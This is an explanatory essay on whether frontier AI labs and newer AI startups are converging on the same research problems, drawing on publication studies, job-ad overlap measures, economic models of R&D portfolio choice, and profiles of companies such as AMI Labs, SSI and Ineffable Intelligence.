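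An older study compared all its models together rather than in pairs. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. Each question had ten options. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong ones, about 23% of them, or eight models, would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. Across the 160 questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, which puts the average near 61%, or about 23 models.

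Models from different companies can give similar answers even to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models from several companies to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 replies fell into two main groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Sampling a second company's model therefore added little variety.

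Correlated errors matter to anyone who uses several models to check each other. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of r, averaging their answers reduces the error only as much as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models would. For example, five models with a correlation of 0.5 reduce the error about as much as 1.7 independent ones.

Similar answers are poor evidence that firms work on the same problems, though. Two companies' chatbots may both compare time to a river even if the companies spend most of their research budgets on different problems. The similarity can come from training on the same web pages, from distillation, or from training that rewards the same polite style. If the Platonic representation hypothesis is right, it could also come from learning about the same world.

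### What the leading labs no longer publish

The main weakness of using papers to compare firms is that the leading labs publish few of them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. They credited five AI companies with 1,527 papers, including 969 from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, which led the field in late 2026, wrote about 8% of these papers, and any average across all of them would mostly describe Google DeepMind.

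The number of public papers also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. A drop in a company's papers on a topic could mean that the company has lost interest in the topic, or that it now considers the work too valuable to publish.

Studies of individual careers show the same loss. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. They compared academics who moved to industry with similar academics who moved to another academic job, because people who change jobs may differ from those who stay. Three years after the move, the number of papers published by those who went to industry had fallen by about 65% relative to those who stayed in academia.

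The gap in papers per researcher between academia and industry has grown. Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Judging by these shares, the average academic published about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher in 2001 and about 4.5 times as many in 2019.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar drop in a different sample. They followed about 150,000 computer scientists and compared those who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with those who took tenure-track jobs at universities. Five years after the move, the company group's AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to the university group's, and its other papers by about 65%. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a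 year are missing from the public record as a result. They treat that figure cautiously because some people may have published more than usual just before the move in order to get hired.

The remaining papers are also a skewed sample. In the same study, people who joined the big companies wrote fewer AI papers overall but more that were highly cited. Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021 and Miserocchi and colleagues' data end in 2023, too early to show the full effect of the race that followed ChatGPT. Neither study gives separate results for OpenAI or Anthropic, so the loss at the leading labs could be larger.

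Selective publishing can badly distort how a lab's research agenda looks from outside. In an invented example, a lab spends 70% of its effort on training better models and 30% on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. If it publishes 2% of its training results and 50% of its interpretability results, about 91% of its papers will be about interpretability. A second lab that did the same work but published 50% of its training results and 2% of its interpretability results would appear to be working on almost entirely different problems.

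Labs can also look more alike than they are because they all publish on the same low-risk subjects. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety papers increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, medical use or legal liability. The companies may neglect these subjects, as Strauss and colleagues argue, or they may study them and keep the results private. If their lawyers give similar advice about what to publish, the companies could produce similar lists of papers even if their research differs.

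### Job advertisements, patents and other traces

Outsiders can fill some of the gap with other traces of a company's work, but each of these has its own blind spot.

| Trace | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Skills a company wants more of, often before a product appears | Work that current staff already cover, and jobs that recruiters fill by approaching people directly |
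| Patents | Inventions the company wants to own | Trade secrets and recent work |
| Hiring of known researchers | Fields the company is willing to pay for | What those people do after they arrive |
| Product releases | Projects that worked and had a market | Failed projects, internal tools and research that will take years |
| Company web articles | Priorities the company wants the public to see | Priorities it prefers to keep quiet |

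Patents give only a partial and delayed view of what firms are working on. Academics who moved to industry obtained 530% more patents a year than similar people who stayed in academia, but Akcigit and colleagues found that the chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, so most researchers still obtain none. Patent offices also normally publish applications 18 months after filing. That is longer than the lag of any developer in the May 2026 comparison, so a rival could match an invention before the application became public.

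Hiring is quicker to observe. When a company recruits several specialists in robotics within a few months, it probably has plans for robotics. Hiring people who work on language models is weaker evidence of a company's plans, because every frontier lab needs them. Product releases have a similar problem. Every leading lab sells a coding agent, but releasing one doesn't show whether coding takes up 10% of the lab's research or 60%.

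Even a single company's apparent priorities can depend on which type of document is studied. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) compares 424 of OpenAI's web articles with 180 of its research publications. The web articles grouped many different concerns under safety. The emphasis of the publications moved from policy in the late 2010s to safety and risk in the early 2020s, and more recently to alignment. Comparing OpenAI's web articles with Anthropic's papers would therefore partly measure differences between the two types of document rather than between the companies.

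Job advertisements give the clearest example of how to calculate overlap between two labs. The usual method is to sort each lab's advertisements into categories, take the smaller of the two shares in each category, and add them up. These figures are invented:

| Category | Lab A | Lab B | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 10% | 10% |
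| Products | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Safety | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The measured overlap between two labs depends on how finely their jobs are categorised. Suppose the overlap is 80%, but all of Lab A's reinforcement-learning jobs are about software and all of Lab B's are about biology. Splitting that category by subject lowers the overlap to 70%. If Lab A's infrastructure jobs are all in data centres and half of Lab B's are in chip design, splitting infrastructure as well lowers it to 55%.

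Studies of papers have the same problem, since the number of topics is partly the researcher's choice. No level of detail is correct for every purpose, so a single overlap figure means little. Overlap figures are more useful for comparing several pairs of labs, or the same pair in different years, using the same categories. If the four broad categories had given an overlap of 60% a year earlier, the rise to 80% would be evidence that the two labs' hiring had converged.

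## Why firms choose the same problems, and which ones do not

Two labs can end up with the same agenda without copying each other, because each may have worked out separately which project is most promising. The sociologist Robert Merton noticed that independent teams often make the same discovery at about the same time, and called these cases "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, concluded tentatively that competition produces too many multiples. Some duplication is sensible because any single attempt can fail, but firms that choose separately tend to pick attempts that would fail for the same reason.

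### Choosing between two methods

Suppose two firms are working on the same problem, and each can try only one method. Method A has a 0.5 chance of working, and method B has a 0.3 chance whether or not A works. If both firms choose the same method, they succeed or fail together. The prize is worth 1, and the firms split it if both succeed.

If its rival has chosen A, a firm that also chooses A expects to win 0.5 × ½ = 0.25 of the prize. If it chooses B instead and B works, it wins the whole prize if A fails and half if A works, so it expects 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½) = 0.225. The table gives a firm's expected winnings in all four cases.

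| | Rival chooses A | Rival chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses A | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Firm chooses B | 0.225 | 0.15 |

Each firm earns more from method A whatever its rival does, so both choose it, and the chance that anyone solves the problem is 0.5. If they chose different methods, the chance would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65.

Neither firm gains from the overlap itself, and each would much rather be the only one working on A. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found more generally that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlated projects as such. The firms in the example overlap because a firm that switched from A to B would lose 0.025 and couldn't collect any of the 0.175 its rival would gain.

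Dasgupta and Maskin's model works the same way but offers a continuous range of projects. The closer two projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Unusual projects cost more or, in another version of the model, are less likely to work. A firm that chooses a project less like its rival's makes it more likely that the rival will succeed when the firm fails. Society benefits because it needs only one solution, whichever firm finds it. The firm ignores this benefit, so under their assumptions the two projects end up too similar.

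Small changes to the example can reverse the result:

| Change, with the rival on A | Expected from A | Expected from B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.225 | A |
| B has a 0.4 chance of working | 0.25 | 0.30 | B |
| A and B can't both work | 0.25 | 0.30 | B |
| A second rival is also on A | 0.17 | 0.20 | B |
| The rival takes the whole prize if both succeed | 0 | 0.15 | B |
| Firms on the same method succeed independently | 0.375 | 0.225 | A |
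| B has a 0.4 chance, but failing when the rival succeeds costs 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | A |

In the basic version, if A works with probability a, choosing B is worthwhile only when B's chance of working is above a/(2 − a). That threshold is about 11% if A is 20% likely to work, 33% if A is 50% likely, and 82% if A is 90% likely. The more reliable the standard method looks, the closer, proportionally, an alternative's chance of working has to be to that of the standard method.

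The assumption that firms using the same method always succeed or fail together makes duplication look especially wasteful. If they succeeded independently, two firms using method A would have a 0.75 chance of solving the problem between them, which is higher than the 0.65 chance if they split up. Real labs fall between these two cases. Two labs that train similar models can still differ in their data, engineering and luck, so a second attempt at the same method has some value.

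Sometimes only one method can be right, and nobody knows in advance which one. B then wins the whole prize whenever it works, and a firm does better by choosing a different method from the others, even with the original 0.3.

Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that more intense competition increases the variety of projects, and that a merger reduces both variety and duplication. The row with a second rival helps to explain this result, which seems to contradict Dasgupta and Maskin. In the example, a third firm does better on B because two others would share A's prize with it. The chance that somebody succeeds then rises from 0.5 to 0.65. So adding competitors can make a field more varied even if each pair of firms is still more alike than it should be.

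### Choosing between problems

In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that firms crowd into "hot" problems, the ones with the highest expected return per researcher.

Suppose solving a problem in coding is worth $2 billion and solving one in materials design is worth $1 billion. A team working alone on either problem has a 40% chance of solving it, and two teams working on the same problem have a 50% chance between them. If both work on coding, each expects half of 0.5 × $2 billion, or $500 million. A team that switched to materials would expect only $400 million, so neither switches. Together they expect $1 billion, but they would expect $1.2 billion if one worked on each problem.

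Crowding sometimes makes sense. If the coding problem were worth $5 billion, two teams working on it would together expect $2.5 billion, slightly more than the $2.4 billion they would expect from taking one problem each.

Society also benefits from spreading researchers out because a valuable problem left unsolved this year can still be solved next year. When a second team stays off that problem, society therefore loses less than the team does. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with problems worth 3 and 1, where one researcher has a 37.5% chance per period of solving either problem, and two on the same problem have a 50% chance that one of them solves it. With only one period, society gains the same whether both researchers take the bigger problem or they take one each. With two periods, society gains about 2.55 if they start on different problems and 2.50 if they both start on the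 bigger one. Competing researchers would still both start on the bigger problem, because each expects 1.25 from doing so and only about 0.90 from starting on the other.

The difference is tiny in that example, but it can be much larger when there are many problems and moving between them is costly. Hopenhayn and Squintani made a rough calculation using estimates of patent values. In it, competing researchers achieved only about 28% of the best possible value at one assumed cost of moving, and about 17% as that cost became very small. They assumed that new problems turn up regardless of what researchers do. In AI, solving one good problem often reveals another, so the loss is probably smaller.

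In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), Daron Acemoglu gave a different reason why firms neglect some technologies. Work on an alternative technology may not pay until years later, and by then somebody else may have improved on it and taken the profit, so firms favour technologies that pay now. He thought researchers with unusual interests or beliefs could partly make up for this, because some of them will pursue an unpopular approach even when it isn't the most profitable.

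### What pushes AI companies together

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room". He argued that everyone had started to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Yann LeCun, who left Meta that month, made a similar complaint in a January 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, describing a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for other approaches. The interview appears in DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching into a dead end*.

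LeCun argued at the VivaTech conference in Paris that none of the labs can risk doing anything different, because they hire the same engineers and chase the same test scores (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). Sutskever has described how the tests could have this effect. A lab wants good scores on release day, so its researchers look at the tests when choosing tasks for reinforcement learning. Two labs that do this will train for much the same tasks, even if they had different plans a year earlier. A company whose research doesn't raise the usual scores can also seem to be falling behind, whatever it has learned.

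Hiring probably has a weaker effect. Someone who moves between labs brings methods that worked, which makes the labs more alike. But that person also knows which experiments failed, and this may lead the new employer to try something else.

Investors and boards have a simpler reason to prefer the standard approach. Sutskever pointed out that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment. They know that more data and compute will get them something, whereas telling researchers to come up with an idea is much riskier. LeCun avoided some of this pressure by basing his company, AMI Labs, in Paris and taking no money from Silicon Valley venture funds, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. But investors don't always favor the standard approach, and they have also put billions of dollars into companies that promise something different.

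Fear of falling behind may be the strongest reason firms choose the same problems. In the last row of the table above, method B would be the better choice without the penalty of 0.2 for failing when the rival succeeds. A firm that copies its rival avoids this penalty because the two fail together. For an AI company, the penalty could be lost customers, departing staff or a failed funding round.

LeCun's account of his last year at Meta illustrates this pressure. Mark Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer both supported his world-model project at FAIR, Meta's research group. But in 2025, the year Llama 4 failed, Zuckerberg set up a new lab to connect FAIR with the Llama organisation, and FAIR was soon working on the new lab's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting publications, and LeCun left. This is one side of the story, but it shows how a company can believe in an alternative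 and still take people off it when its main product is in trouble.

Firms copy what has been shown to work, which is the best reply to Sutskever's and LeCun's doubts about current methods. Sutskever predicted in 2025 that these methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but over the following year scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster than before. At VivaTech in 2026, LeCun described large language models as a way to spread knowledge rather than generate it, but by September AI had solved a major open problem in mathematics. Both men also run companies that benefit if investors believe them.

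The labs' shared choice has turned out well so far. That doesn't prove they chose the best method, because nobody has spent a comparable amount on the alternatives. Sutskever's main complaint is that models need far more data than people to learn something, and a model could prove a famous conjecture and still have that problem.

The labs could also change direction later. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten highlights the argument that they are content to scale while scaling works, and could all start looking for a new approach at once if it stopped. The transistor is a partial precedent for such a quick change. Dasgupta and Maskin cite historians who thought that by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have built one just from learning that it was possible. But semiconductor research was already well advanced in many places. If every AI lab has neglected the groundwork for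 the next method, they will take longer to follow whoever finds it, and may all spend that time searching in the same places.

### Companies with a different method

A company that would always finish behind its rivals on the standard method has good reason to try another. In the example, if the rival takes the whole prize whenever both succeed, a firm gets nothing from A and 0.15 from B. Most neolabs are in roughly this position because they have much less compute than the leading labs.

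**Safe Superintelligence (SSI)** has named the problem it is working on but keeps its method secret. Sutskever wants to know why models are so much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to something new. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student, who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, will probably have the better career. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt.

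Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move from few examples, since our ancestors needed those skills. It can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from so few, because those skills are too recent. Sutskever concludes that people have some general way of learning that machines lack. He thinks machines could have it too, although neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make it harder to reproduce.

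He told Patel that he had ideas about how to do this but couldn't discuss them, and SSI had no product yet. He reported "quite good progress" over the previous year, but outsiders had no way to check this or to tell whether the secrecy was protecting a good idea.

SSI's business plan is also unusual, because its default is to work directly towards superintelligence without competing in the market on the way. Sutskever said this might change because the work could take too long, or because the public might benefit from seeing powerful AI earlier. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. If SSI raised nothing more, its $3 billion would pay for $600 million of work a year over five years, but only $150 million a year over 20. Slow progress would therefore put pressure on SSI to sell something, and the easiest thing to sell might be a model much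 like those of other firms.

**AMI Labs** (Advanced Machine Intelligence) is working on a different problem with a different method, and LeCun has been much more open about the general idea. The company wants to build world models that a system could use to compare the results of several possible actions before choosing one. Brown University (2026) reports his view that this requires training on images, video, audio and scientific data instead of large amounts of text. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said such systems should have lasting memory, plan and reason, and be safe by design rather than through later fine-tuning.

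The method is called JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. A system that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A JEPA model turns the scene into a shorter list of features and predicts those instead. It might learn to predict that a cup sliding off a table will fall, without predicting every reflection on the cup's surface.

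Smith (2025) reported that AMI was discussing a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had launched, and the company later raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that early results, in papers from LeCun's circle in late May 2026, supported the training target used in JEPA models but also showed that current models are brittle. These results are some evidence for the theory, but they don't yet show that a machine built on it can plan reliably in an unfamiliar place.

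AMI's progress has since become harder to follow. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September, names AMI as a leading example. This is a little surprising, given that talk of restricting publications was one of the reasons LeCun left Meta.

LeCun's case is strongest for machines that have to deal with the physical world. In July 2026 he called language models "completely useless" for real signals such as industrial sensor data, and blamed this for the lack of domestic robots (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He could be right about robots and still be wrong that language models are a dead end for most intellectual work. He has predicted that the industry will recognise the shift to world models by early 2027.

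Interest in world models is already growing. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) calls them the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limits in language models. If many more companies start working on them, AMI could become part of a second large group of firms working on the same problems.

**Ineffable Intelligence** seems to be betting on reinforcement learning, judging by its founders. Its chief executive, David Silver, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and FutureSearch lists two other former DeepMind researchers, Junhyuk Oh and Wojciech Czarnecki, as co-founders. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, because human data can improve it only up to a point. Silver had earlier led the work on AlphaGo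 Zero, which learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The leading labs also use reinforcement learning, but only after pre-training on human text, so how much Ineffable differs from them depends on how much human data it starts with. Sutskever told Patel that he liked self-play because it needs compute but no data, but he thought its older form was too narrow and taught mainly skills such as negotiation and strategy. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most work. Most of the evidence for Ineffable's approach comes from its founders' earlier projects, so it is too early to know whether the company can get around these limits.

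### Different products from familiar methods

Thinking Machines is one company with a different product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it to make AI that people can understand and adapt to their own needs. It raised about $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025. That October it released Tinker, a service that handles the difficult computing work while customers train open-weight models on their own data. Tinker gives customers more control than an ordinary chatbot does, but the underlying models came from developers such as Meta and Alibaba, and the training methods were familiar.

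**Reflection AI** differs mainly in who can use its models. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build leading open-weight models in the United States, as an alternative to Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's. This could matter a great deal to a company or government that doesn't want to rely on Chinese models. But it adds little variety to how models are built, because letting people download a model doesn't change how it was trained.

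These companies may still develop new methods, and a company's product can lead it to do different research. A firm whose customers all want to train their own models will probably learn more about training models cheaply than a firm with a popular chatbot. But a flaw in large language models would hurt the first firm almost as much as it would hurt OpenAI.

**Discovery Loop** is too new to classify. FutureSearch lists the founders as Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all of whom held senior posts at Google or Google DeepMind. The firm had announced no other staff and had one job posting, for a "small, in-person team". The founders helped create many of the methods the leading labs now use. They may know better than anyone what those methods lack, or they may simply want to build a better version of them.

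### Differences among the largest labs

The largest labs differ more in emphasis than in method. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all trained large language models and improved them with reinforcement learning. In 2025 Google DeepMind also released Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene the user can move around in. OpenAI released a new version of its video generator, Sora. Anthropic released no image or video generator and put much of its effort into coding agents. Google DeepMind also has a long record in science, including the protein-structure system AlphaFold.

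Of these examples, Genie 3 differs most clearly in method, because it is a kind of world model. But it generates the whole image, which LeCun thinks is a mistake, so two companies working on "world models" may still be taking different approaches.

A large lab has more reason than two competing firms to try several methods. If one company owned both teams in the example, it would keep the whole prize whichever method worked. It would expect 0.65 from trying both methods and 0.5 from putting both teams on A, so it would try both as long as the change cost less than 0.15. This may be why the largest companies look more varied inside than their main products suggest. However, one executive can end this variety, as the trouble at FAIR shows.

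Sutskever expects the labs' systems to specialize in different areas. He thinks one company might spend heavily to become very good at some complicated area of the economy, another might do the same for litigation, and neither would want to repeat the other's investment. Patel objected that a system able to learn any job would let one company cover all of them. Sutskever accepted the argument as valid but had a strong intuition that things would go differently in practice. He still thought, though, as he had in 2023, that the companies' technical approaches would probably converge eventually.

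### Judging whether an agenda is really different

A useful test of whether a company has a different agenda is what it would build if its central idea failed. If it would keep building mostly what its competitors build, it has a different product or an extra feature. If it would have to start again, or would turn to something else that its competitors don't do, it probably has a different agenda. The fallbacks in this table are guesses based on each company's stated aims and its founders' experience.

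| Company | Central idea | Likely fallback | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Predicting features of video and sensor data | Another kind of world model, perhaps for robots | Problem and method |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning mainly from experience | Reinforcement learning on top of a language model | Method |
| Thinking Machines | Letting customers adapt models | Other products based on language models | Product |
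| Reflection AI | Leading open-weight models from the United States | Closed models made in the same way | Who can use the models |
| SSI | Making models generalise like people | Unknown | Problem, and possibly method |

The test works because it shows which companies would fail together. If large language models stopped improving next year, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI would be in trouble along with the largest labs, while AMI might do better than before. A count of independent attempts at strong AI should therefore list AMI separately but group the other two with the largest labs.

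Companies rarely announce what they would do if their approach turned out to be wrong, so outsiders have to infer this from what they buy and whom they hire. A company that rents general-purpose chips and hires people from OpenAI could become an ordinary language-model lab in months, but the switch would be expensive for one that collects sensor data from factories and recruits roboticists.

A company whose agenda is different today may not keep it, especially if it runs short of money before its idea works. Some companies have already moved to more common approaches after earlier ideas disappointed them. MiniMax returned to ordinary attention. OpenAI put a great deal of work into a system that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, then disbanded its robotics team and concentrated on language models. DeepMind became famous for systems that learned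 to play games, and now builds Gemini, a direct competitor to ChatGPT. In 2016 both OpenAI and DeepMind would have looked quite different from a typical language-technology firm, and few people would have guessed that they would fall back on the same approach.
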